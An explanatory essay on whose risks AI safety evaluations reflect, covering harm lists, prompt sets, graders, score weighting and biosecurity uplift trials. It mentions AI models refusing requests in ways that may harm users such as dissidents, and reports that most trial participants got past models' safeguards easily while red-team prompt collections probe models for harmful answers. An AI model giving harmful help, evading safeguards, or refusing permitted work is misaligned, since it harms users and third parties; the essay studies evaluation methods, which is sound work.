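# Whose Risks Count in AI Safety Evaluations: The Unstated Populations Behind Prompts, Red Teams and Graders

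## What a reference population is and why every safety score has one

A safety evaluation gives an AI model a set of prompts and has graders judge whether its answers are harmful. Developers run these tests before they release a language model, and outside groups run them afterwards. The usual result is a violation rate, the share of answers judged harmful. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 published safety evaluations and found that 79% report a pass-or-fail share of this kind as their main or only measure.

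That share depends on the model and on the people who listed the harms, wrote the prompts, attacked the model and judged its responses. The reference population of a safety score is the people whose uses, risks and judgments the score reflects, whether or not anyone chose them. This population matters because people act on the scores. On December 1, 2026, the comparison service Artificial Analysis launched an index that merges four public evaluations and one of its own. Its launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), lists helping users and decision-makers choose a model as one of the index's aims.

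### From a list of harms to a violation rate

AILuminate, a safety evaluation from the industry association MLCommons, is a good worked example because its makers documented nearly every step. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

A safety evaluation begins with a harm list, the categories it tests for. AILuminate has twelve, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Each has a written rule for which answers are acceptable. Under the rule for specialized advice, a medical or legal answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders ignore whether the advice is correct. An MLCommons working group chose the harms by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers.

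The prompt set comes next. It is the fixed collection of inputs that every model under test receives. MLCommons paid three suppliers to produce it. The official set has 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each harm. MLCommons keeps the prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Software sends each prompt to the model and records one answer, with no follow-up.

A grader, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each answer breaks the rules. In AILuminate, a panel of language models does this, and people rate a small share of the answers to check the panel. Other software then converts the verdicts into a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

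Human graders are instructed to apply the written policy regardless of their personal views. This probably makes them more consistent, but it moves the decision from the graders to whoever wrote the policy, so the verdict still depends on people's judgment.

### What survey research and psychological testing contribute

Survey researchers have long distinguished between the people a study is about and the people it can reach. The target population is the group to which the researchers want their result to apply. The sampling frame is the list, or the nearest thing to a list, from which they draw their sample. Coverage error is the mismatch between the two. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) gives the example of researchers who want to study Dutch adolescents and recruit them through high schools. Adolescents who don't attend high school have no chance of entering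 the sample, so the findings hold only for those who do.

A bigger sample from the same schools reduces random error but still excludes the missing adolescents. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts survey theory to data from online platforms, repeats the textbook point that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn". A frame can also wrongly include units from outside the target population, which the *Coverage error* entry in the University of Michigan's survey glossary calls out-of-scope. A prompt that no real user would ever send is a rough equivalent.

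In a safety evaluation, the target population is the people a safety claim is meant to be about, such as all users of a product and everyone its answers can affect. A coverage gap is a part of that population that had little or no chance of entering the evaluation. Safety evaluations also have a weaker statistical basis than surveys with a sound sampling frame, which can draw names at random and so justify their margins of error. No one has a list of all the harmful requests that people will send to a chatbot. Prompt writers mostly invent or adapt their prompts, so a margin of error calculated from the number of prompts reflects only chance variation within that collection and doesn't account for the people outside it.

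Psychological testing adds the idea of a norm group, the people whose results give a test score its meaning. Hospitals often assess the personality of people who offer to donate a kidney. Hurst, Locke and Osborne (2010), in *Evaluation of potential kidney donors with the personality assessment inventory*, tested 434 such candidates and found that they scored 5 to 7 points above the mean of the test's original norm group. The scale has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the difference is at least half a standard deviation. Where this shift applies, a candidate's score of 56 looks somewhat unusual against the original norms but ordinary among donors, even though the candidate's answers are the same.

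Test makers therefore have to describe their norm groups. The profession's standards, reproduced in the course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require norms to "refer to clearly described populations". A report on norms should give the population sampled, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, any weighting and the dates of testing.

A norm group consists of other people who took the test. A safety evaluation tests a model, so its violation rate has no norm group, and the people involved are part of the measuring instrument. The pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen through the skin, is a closer parallel in this respect, which Gaikwad (2026) draws in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Makers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned subjects, and the calibration was sound for those subjects. But a 2020 study that Gaikwad recounts found that the devices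 missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Gaikwad argues that safety evaluations have the same defect, and calls the difference between the population an evaluation was written for and the population that receives the system a "threat-model coverage gap".

A developer can change the target population by rewording a press release, because it depends on what someone claims about the score. The reference population depends on how the score was produced, and changing it requires new prompts, graders or weights.

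### Users, misusers, the people harmed and the people who judge

"The people behind a score" can mean at least four groups, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion. In a fraud case, for example, a swindler asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank, and a pensioner who has never used a chatbot loses money to the scam. A contractor in another country decides whether the letter counts as harmful. Meanwhile, millions of ordinary customers use the same chatbot for recipes and homework.

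Those ordinary customers are the users, and the more of them there are, the more a given violation rate matters. Yu and colleagues built a trial evaluation around mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. After accounting for how many teenagers each product reaches and how severe the shortfalls were, the researchers estimated the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5. The estimate rests on assumed usage figures, but the main reason for the gap is that gpt-5.6-sol reaches far more teenagers. Users also differ in what they need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of the company's models, has a separate section for one specific group, users under 18.

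Most of the prompts in an evaluation may imitate misusers, people who set out to get something harmful, even if misusers are a tiny share of users. AILuminate's prompts represent two personas, one naive and one with a basic understanding of AI safety measures, and Ghosh and colleagues describe both as "malicious or vulnerable users". That phrase groups a would-be poisoner, who threatens other people, with a person in crisis, who is personally at risk.

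The people harmed can be users, as in self-harm, or third parties, as in fraud, defamation and hate. The same answer can also harm some users more than others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models. They had a fourth language model grade the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a user whose life situation was described. On a seven-point scale, the generic grade averaged about 5, "safe". For users with several compounding problems, such as illness, debt and isolation, the same answers dropped to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For users with few such problems, they stayed at 5 or 6. The researchers conclude that a grader who knows nothing about the user falls back on an implicit "average user". They did not validate the grading model against human experts, and they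 warn that the exact figures depend on its instructions, but the drop appeared for all three models and both subjects.

In a follow-up, the researchers added up to five personal details to each prompt to test whether users could close this gap by saying more about themselves. At best, this narrowed the gap between the two grades.

The people who judge are the graders and those who write the graders' rules. They need not belong to any of the other groups, and may know that they don't. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of varied ethnicity, age and gender how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them. The raters saw more harm to others than to themselves, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. An evaluation's violation rate therefore depends on which of the two questions it asks.

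Published documents often don't describe the judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on the crowd workers who help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It covers fair pay and safe working conditions but doesn't give the workers' countries, languages or ages.

### The score as a formula

The whole procedure fits in one line. Let $k$ stand for a harm category and $i$ for a prompt in it:

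$$S = \sum_{k} w_k \cdot \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} h_{ki}$$

Here $S$ is the score, and lower is safer. $w_k$ is the weight of category $k$, with all weights adding up to 1. $n_k$ is the number of prompts in the category, and $h_{ki}$ is the share of graders who call the answer to prompt $i$ harmful. In words: for each category, average the graders' verdicts over the prompts, multiply by the category's weight, and add everything up. People chose every term. (Whether $S$ tracks harm in the world at all is a further question, which critics of benchmarks raise on other grounds.)

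A plain average over AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would give each harm one twelfth of the total, so defamation would count as much as suicide. Equal weights are a choice, but they don't look like one, so nobody has to defend them. Weighting each harm by how often people raise the subject can change which one looks worse. Yu and colleagues tested an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 80.6% of test prompts on violence and extremism and 84.8% of those on sexual content. On refusals alone, the model does worse on violence. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by its frequency gives roughly 9 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.5 for violence. (The paper's table shows violence with the larger result, which is inconsistent with its own inputs.) These weights have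 a reference population too, the people whose conversations ended up in WildChat. Weighting by severity would also be defensible, and it would move violence back up.

The average over prompts gives every prompt in a category equal weight. If 950 of 1,000 fraud prompts describe American bank scams, the fraud score is nearly a score for American bank scams. A kind of fraud that no prompt describes has a weight of zero, however common it is.

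The last term, $h_{ki}$, depends on who grades and on how the evaluators combine the verdicts. If two graders out of five call an answer harmful, the answer adds 0.4 to the sum under the formula above, but nothing under the majority vote that many evaluators use instead. Recruiting a varied pool of graders only partly helps. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that when only a few people label each item, the person whose background is relevant to that item will often not be among them. Training on labels from an unrepresentative pool also made models worse at predicting whether a text is offensive in the experiments of *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025).

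### Two models, two groups

The choice of people can affect a comparison between models, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B use a chatbot in different ways, perhaps in different languages. Model X gives harmful answers to 1% of group A's prompts and 20% of group B's. For model Y, the rates are 3% and 5%. There is one harm category and all the graders agree, so only the mix of prompts from the two groups can vary.

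| Share of prompts from group B | Model X | Model Y | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | X |
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.2% | X |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.0% | Y |

If $b$ is group B's share, X scores $1 + 19b$ percent and Y scores $3 + 2b$ percent. The scores are equal when $17b = 2$, or when B's share is just under 12%. X ranks first below that share and Y ranks first above it, even though neither model has changed.

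Whether the 50/50 mix is the fair one depends on the claim being made. Suppose group B makes up 10% of users, and 1,000 users send one prompt each. X then produces 29 harmful answers, 9 to group A and 20 to group B. Y produces 32, of which 27 go to group A and 5 to group B. A buyer who wants the fewest harmful answers overall should pick X. A buyer who wants no group to face a high risk should pick Y, since under X a member of group B is twenty times as likely to get a harmful answer as a member of group A. Both buyers can defend their choice, but only if they know the mix and the separate rates. The second buyer can't choose from the overall rates alone, which are 2.9% for X and 3.2% for Y.

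The top row of the table shows the coverage gap. With no prompts from group B, X appears three times as safe as Y, and increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 100,000 would only make that result look more certain.

A model with the lower rate in both groups would still rank ahead under any mix, though its score would change. The mix also matters little when rates are similar across groups. For example, working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and almost any grader would say so. The choice of people can affect the result much more for advice on debt or medication, insults that depend on local history, and requests in languages that developers seldom test.

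## The harms and the misusers an evaluation assumes

Before anyone writes a prompt, the makers of a safety evaluation decide which harms count and what kind of person they expect to ask for help causing them. Both decisions limit whose risks the score can reflect.

### Where harm lists come from

A working group chose AILuminate's twelve harms by consensus, but many evaluation developers start from an existing document. Of the 210 evaluations that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79 (38%) explicitly tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

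One such document is a company's acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States, and found 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appear in 26 policies and discrimination in 21, but only 8 mention medical advice and 7 mention weapons. Klyman counted explicit mentions, and a general ban on illegal activity may cover some of the rest. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, while that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Developers also use these policies to keep competitors from using their models. A harm list copied from them therefore starts from what companies want to forbid their customers, which only partly overlaps with what hurts people.

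The policies resemble the content-moderation rules that websites and social platforms wrote long before chatbots existed. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, keeps its restrictions in a section called Community Guidelines, and the developer Mistral has a chat moderation policy. Moderation rules mostly deal with what people publish, such as pornography, hate speech and spam. They are less suited to harms such as a landlord's software turning down an applicant.

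Other evaluation makers start from an academic taxonomy. For *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) kept five of the six risk areas in a 2021 taxonomy. They dropped the sixth, which covered automation, access and environmental harms, because they assumed a model that handles only text and can't operate other software. From the remaining areas they derived 12 types of harm, about 60 specific risks and 939 questions. The assumption was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it also excluded people who may never use a chatbot, such as workers whose jobs automation threatens.

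Laws are another source, and some list specific risks. Chinese guidance from 2024 names 31 risks that developers of generative AI must guard against, from gender discrimination to the subversion of state power.

### AIR-Bench 2024 and the weight of a category

*AIR-Bench 2024* draws its harms from laws and company policies, and its makers recorded the source of each one. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote its prompts from a taxonomy that largely the same team set out in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024).

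The taxonomy uses eight government documents. Two are European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act. One is the October 2023 American executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The other five are Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, research ethics, synthetic media and generative AI. The researchers also used 16 policies from nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in the United States, Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Stability AI in Britain, and DeepSeek and Baidu in China. They read every document line by line and merged overlapping entries by hand. This produced 314 specific categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then 4.

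No law from Africa, Latin America or South Asia contributed to the list. The researchers also left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because they judged them too general to add new categories. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is a long list, but it gives more influence to companies whose lawyers write detailed policies.

Some of the categories are regional. "Disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, appears only in Chinese rules and Chinese companies' policies. Only OpenAI's 2024 policy covers deterring people from democratic participation. The American order covered harm to workers' rights and job quality, which none of the company policies mention. The taxonomy's makers say that some of the Chinese requirements amount to censorship. Yet AIR-Bench scores models by refusal rate, the share of risky requests they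 turn down, and treats a refusal as the safe answer in every category. A model therefore scores higher if it refuses to help with a text the Chinese authorities would call subversive, even though the refusal may harm a dissident who needs that help.

An evaluation's measured coverage depends on the list of harms it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier evaluations with their 45 broader categories. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older prompt collections, covered 32 of them (71%). HEx-PHI, based on the policies of OpenAI and Meta, covered 23, and HarmBench, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, covered 12. All three omitted automated decisions about people, non-consensual nudity and discrimination, which are serious gaps. They also omitted "disrupting social order", which lowers their measured coverage by the same amount as each of the other omissions. A list built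 from other countries' laws would give different figures.

A long list also contains weights that nobody chose directly. Zeng and colleagues wrote five to ten basic prompts for each of the 314 categories and then added reworded versions, for a total of 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. Each category therefore counts roughly equally in an average over all prompts. But the team had split some subjects much more finely than others. For privacy, they paired every kind of violation with every kind of sensitive data, producing 72 categories. For discrimination, they paired every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, producing 60. They split no other subject this way, and these two make up 42% of the list.

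The table shows what share of a total score each top-level group would receive if all categories counted equally. That share depends on the level at which categories are counted.

| Group of harms | 4 groups equal | 16 categories equal | 45 categories equal | 314 categories equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 25% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Content safety | 25% | 31% | 38% | 25% |
| Societal | 25% | 31% | 31% | 17% |
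| Legal and rights | 25% | 25% | 18% | 46% |

Every column uses equal weighting, but legal and rights-related harms make up 18% of the score when the 45 categories count equally and 46% when the 314 do. A hypothetical model that refuses 60% of risky requests in that group and 90% in the other three would score 85% under the first weighting and 76% under the second. Weighting by how often each kind of request occurs in real use would give yet another score.

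Fine-grained categories are still useful because they can show that a single harm falls on different people. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, refused about 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people. The rate was above 90% for insurance eligibility but below 20% for housing and employment, so the average is a poor guide for a tenant or a job applicant. Zeng and colleagues published the detailed results, so anyone who prefers to weight the categories differently can do so.

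A list also goes out of date when its sources change. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its specific ban on military and warfare uses, and newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the AIR-Bench prompts in that category. That low refusal rate is a serious failure under the company's old policy but may not be one under the new policy.

### What most harm lists leave out

AIR-Bench is better documented than most evaluations. For their review, Yu and colleagues searched for safety-related terms in the titles and abstracts of preprints and of papers from the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences. They kept English-language papers that introduced a safety evaluation and coded them in batches. After 160 papers, further batches of 10 to 15 produced no new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. A second team member checked each assignment.

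They sorted the evaluations by whether the makers were aware of a risk and whether anyone understood it. In 170 of the 210 (81%), the makers tested only predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a standard set of known attacks. Another 33 tested for new forms of dangers that researchers expect but don't yet understand well. Five covered problems that other fields have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, and two tested for behavior nobody had foreseen.

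Yu and colleagues list unequal harm to vulnerable groups among the problems that are documented but overlooked. This suggests that many coverage gaps persist even though the harms are known. Fairness and ethics researchers have described these harms for years, but their findings rarely reach the people who write safety tests.

No evaluation can cover every risk, but readers can allow for omissions that its makers disclose. Only 72 of the evaluations (34%) state which risks they don't cover. For the other 138, a reader who finds no failures in some area has to work out whether the model did well there or wasn't tested.

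Severity gets even less attention. Only 36 evaluations distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the ranking, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Most of the others rely on the makers' own judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues took a better approach in their trial evaluation on teenagers' mental health. They used expert judgments to convert a four-level clinical scale for the urgency of a young person's needs into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counts ten times as much as the lowest level above zero, whereas equal steps would have made it count three times as much. Other experts might choose different weights, but they can see these ones and dispute them.

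The review's counts are better evidence of common practice than of exact shares, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Stopping when new papers bring no new patterns is a sound way to find out what kinds of practice exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample. The review is also restricted to English, so it misses evaluations described only in Chinese, for example. Still, the figure of 14 out of 210 would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion about severity.

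### The misuser behind the prompts

A list of harms doesn't specify who wants the harmful thing or how they try to get it. AILuminate covers two kinds of user, one naive and one slightly more sophisticated. Zeng and colleagues worded the AIR-Bench prompts so that a human reader would recognize the bad intention. The *Do-Not-Answer* team noticed that a question such as how to scare someone might come from an adult playing with a child, so they rewrote such questions around a clearly risky situation or deleted them.

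*Do-Not-Answer* includes only questions that a model should never simply comply with, which makes grading easier. The paper acknowledges that this may also bias the mix of questions. The assumed misuser becomes someone who announces a bad purpose, which leaves out a fraudster who asks for a polite payment reminder from a bank. A model could do very well against misusers who announce their purpose and still give the fraudster everything they need.

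Skill matters too, but more for some harms than others. Almost anyone can harass a former partner, with or without a chatbot. Making a biological weapon is difficult, so researchers try to measure uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as an increase in human capability resulting from access to AI. This increase depends on what the person could already do.

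A novice needs help with nearly everything and may not notice when an answer is wrong. An informed user, such as someone with some university biology, can ask more precise questions and catch mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that informed users may gain more than novices for this reason. An expert can already do the routine work and benefits mainly if the model saves a lot of time or provides something experts lack.

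Some invented numbers show why the choice matters. Suppose that AI doubles everyone's chance of success at a harmful project. Among 1,000 novices, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which adds one success. Among 20 informed users, it rises from 5% to 10%, which also adds one. A trial with novices alone would miss half of the added risk. The other half would be hard to detect, because so few novices succeed with or without AI.

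### Who takes part in the novice trials

The largest recent trials recruited novices, but the word covers quite different people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a physical laboratory in summer 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had people without biological training answer questions and solve problems on a computer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning exercise that the AI developer Reflection ran before releasing a model.

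| Trial | Participants | What they did | Attacker they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people from the Boston area, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | A beginner without outside help |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 self-described biology novices: 10 from non-science fields and 47 from science and engineering who could program | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks, taking up to 13 hours | Several kinds of non-biologist |
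| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people, 10 for each of two models | A written plan, with no laboratory work | A "novice threat actor" |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to be adults who read English well enough to follow technical instructions and were free for 39 four-hour sessions. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of these novices were partway to being informed users. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and the materials, but no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

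Of the group with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without. The researchers had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%, so they had greatly overestimated what the novices could do. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence against a huge effect on this group with the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

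Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with language models. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about three and a half times. On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, novices with language models did better than experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language model.

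The results probably differ mainly because answering questions is easier than working at a bench. But the participants differed as well. Those in the Zhang study were new to biology, but some had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, and the researchers say their novices ranged up to "expert red teamers". This experience matters most for the finding that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. A group without it might have had more trouble. The study's section on participants gives their fields and programming experience but not their countries.

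In the Beam report, Reflection tested whether its model would help a novice more than Kimi K3, a model from another developer, with ten people using each. Only three of the twenty people scored above zero, one using Beam and two using Kimi K3, and Reflection reports that the result isn't statistically significant. Other trials have been about as small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025 of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, with 8 and 10 participants. In groups this small, one unusually capable person can decide the outcome.

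There is less evidence about more skilled attackers. The same list includes a 2024 trial in which OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, a now very old model. Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI and found no sign that they did. However, they could test this on only one task, and their participants had too little experience for the result to provide strong evidence. The claim that informed users gain more than novices is plausible but largely untested.

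Automated tests have the same problem. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in many biology tests for AI, using technical language, but people read the scores as predictions of how much a model would help a novice. A model may answer an expert's question correctly and still be of little use to someone who wouldn't know to ask it.

### Do catastrophic harms need a stated population?

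A reader might accept this argument for insults or debt advice but reject it for the worst harms. A pandemic would threaten people everywhere, so the reader could argue that a test for help with biological weapons concerns everyone and has no specific population to state.

This is mostly right about victims. A pandemic would be worse where hospitals are weak, but people in every country have a strong reason to want a model to refuse to help cause one. It also matters little who grades the answers when a model is asked for something like instructions for a nerve agent.

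Developers usually want to claim more than that a model refuses dangerous requests. They may want to claim, for example, that it gives attackers no meaningful help. The target population of that claim is everyone who might attempt an attack. The best laboratory evidence comes from a study by Hong and colleagues, whose participants were English-speaking beginners in one American city. Most were undergraduates, and they worked individually for hourly pay. The study doesn't cover trained biologists, organized groups or people with years to spend, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The choice of attacker may well have been sensible, but it was a judgment by particular people. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, as did representatives of two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an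 industry body.

The Boston trial was also limited by language, since every participant had to be proficient in English. A model might be less helpful in another language, or might refuse less often, and a trial in English can't show which.

The protections an attacker faces also vary from place to place. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so their participants never had to get past a supplier who checks customers or a regulator who inspects premises. Where such checks are strict, a model's advice may not help an attacker, but where they are weak, the same advice may be the last thing the attacker was missing. The trials also differed in the models' own safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that developers add to catch dangerous requests, while participants in the Zhang study had to deal with whatever safeguards the models had. The Hong trial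 is therefore about what a model could do for an attacker, while the Zhang study is closer to what a customer can get from it.

These limits bias the results in different directions. Giving novices a free laboratory makes them look more dangerous than they would be at home, while leaving out trained biologists makes the overall risk look smaller than it is. Without a description of the assumed attacker, readers can't tell which error is larger for the country or threat they are worried about.

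## Where the prompts come from

A harm list can include fraud, but testing a model for it requires specific prompts, such as a request for a fake invoice from a roofing company. Evaluation makers write these prompts themselves, buy them from suppliers, fill in templates, mine the web, search logs of real conversations, or have a language model produce them. The method they choose affects whose frauds the test includes.

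### What the open collections contain

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count of prompt sources. It reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Röttger and colleagues published a first list of 44 in January 2024 and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, where other researchers and practitioners could see it and suggest additions. These suggestions added 51 datasets, and following the references in the papers behind those 95 added another 49. A keyword search would have missed relevant datasets that never mention "safety", but this method probably favors work already known to people who discuss AI online in English, so the review may undercount datasets in other languages.

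People wrote 70 of the 144 datasets by hand, and the writers were usually the researchers who published them. Another 26 came from templates. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, language models wrote 21 in full, most often some version of GPT-3.5. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and chatbots, and 113 are only in English.

The share of new datasets that took prompts from older ones grew from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024. Röttger and colleagues read this as a sign that the field is maturing. That may be right, but reuse can also carry a gap in one old collection into many new ones.

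Developers used few of these datasets when they released models. The top 50 entries on a public leaderboard in July 2024 corresponded to 29 models, and developers had published safety results for 16 of them. Together, the releases used only 14 open datasets, six of them just once. For 11 of the 16 models, developers relied at least partly on private prompts, so outsiders can't tell who wrote those prompts.

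The review stops in December 2024, and newer counts measure other features of evaluations. Yu and colleagues didn't record where prompts came from, but they found that 186 of the 210 evaluations they examined (89%) use fixed data and 143 (68%) test only single exchanges. A prompt set fixed in 2023 can't include a scam invented in 2026, and single-exchange tests miss users who get into trouble over weeks of conversation.

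### Prompts that people write

When researchers write the prompts, the test covers the risks they know about or think to look up. Many of them work in the United States, home to 16 of the 20 organizations with the most datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* review. The other four are in Italy, Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of hostile prompts. The interviewees lived in eight countries, but all had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. One, a research scientist in Israel, described building a dataset about stigmas. The team asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another, doing research abroad, struggled to decide whether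 prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home.

Writing the missing prompts reveals such gaps. *MinorBench* (2025) is a set of 299 handwritten prompts about risks to children. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, refused 4.3% of them under one system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and 97.0% under another. A school considering the model would learn little from its general safety score.

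Paid suppliers, such as those MLCommons used for AILuminate, can hire writers from places where few researchers live, but the writers still follow the client's instructions. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a test from a company that sells data to AI developers, has 1,000 human-written prompts and focuses on harm that is "universally recognized as problematic". This focus probably makes grading easier, but it excludes harms on which people disagree, such as an insult that only one community recognizes. When the prompts are confidential, as AILuminate's are, outsiders can't check what is missing.

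### How practitioners reuse and drop prompts

Ten of the 22 interviewees worked with existing datasets. Some took whatever was available at the time. Another picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the results comparable. Comparability is a good scientific reason, but reusing datasets keeps old prompts in circulation. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page from a Stanford project on AI measurement, covers 81 models tested on the same 100 blunt requests. It marks the test as saturated, which usually means so many models do well that the test barely distinguishes between them. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* covers 81 models tested on 995 prompts from earlier human attacks on chatbots.

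People who reuse prompts also adopt the original makers' idea of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely challenged that idea, though some were selective about which prompts they used. One interviewee sampled mostly prompts about illegal acts and few about fake celebrity news, which seemed less severe. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Two complained that the popular collections AdvBench and BeaverTails contain many rewordings of the same request. A plain average counts each rewording separately, which gives that request extra weight.

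Programs also do some of the selection. One interviewee ran a moderation tool over real conversations to find hostile prompts, then kept only those where a second program judged the chatbot's answer harmful. This builds a hard test efficiently, but it removes every request the chatbot handled well, so the failure rate on the remaining prompts is a poor estimate of how often users receive harmful answers.

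The interviewers often found no answer to the question of "risk for whom". Participants assessed risks for a generic population and didn't write prompts with particular users in mind, such as children or older adults. Only three of the 22 participants came from industry, and the researchers recruited through public datasets and papers, so the study is weaker evidence about the private prompt sets of large developers.

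### Templates and text from the web

HolisticBias, one of the datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* review, combines 26 templates (sentences with blanks) with about 600 descriptive terms to produce 459,800 test cases. The test cases cover a group only if someone put a word for it on the list of terms.

Templates also leave out most of a person's situation. Yu and colleagues criticize a bias test that describes two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. Real patients ask about their own symptoms and medicines. A model could pass the test and still give worse medical advice to someone who mentions being obese.

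Prompts taken from web text include people whom no researcher thought of, but only those who write in public. Someone who would tell only a chatbot about a violent partner is unlikely to appear in them. RealToxicityPrompts, an early and influential collection, has 100,000 prompts from web text for a model to continue. An automatic classifier scored them for toxicity. The format is also wrong for current products, since people ask chatbots questions and seldom give them half a sentence to finish. Röttger and colleagues make this objection, but they found RealToxicityPrompts in three of the 29 model releases.

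### Prompts written by language models

A language model can cheaply produce thousands of prompts, which could in principle be about anyone. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) used this method to replace the prompts of AIR-Bench 2024. For each harm category, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight candidates, each with a randomly chosen persona added to its instructions. GPT-5.4, a larger model, criticized every draft, and GPT-5.4-mini revised it. A person could then choose the best five, but that step was optional.

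The researchers wanted the personas to vary only the phrasing, and they instructed the models to minimize any other change a persona introduced. A nurse persona and a truck driver persona would therefore ask for the same thing in different words, without raising the risks specific to their work.

The instructions also called for prompts with clear bad intentions. Moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so both models received a perfect score of 1.00. These scores don't show how either model would answer a fraudster who asks politely.

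The average score of 14 models on English prompts fell by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompts changed and the judge model (the program that grades the answers) stayed the same. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20, while Llama 3.3 70B rose by 0.03. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, dropping from fourth place to ninth. Wording explains only part of the change, because half of the new prompts open with an appeal to authority and the new set has 21 extra categories. Still, a buyer comparing Kimi K2 with its rivals would reach different conclusions from the two versions of the same evaluation.

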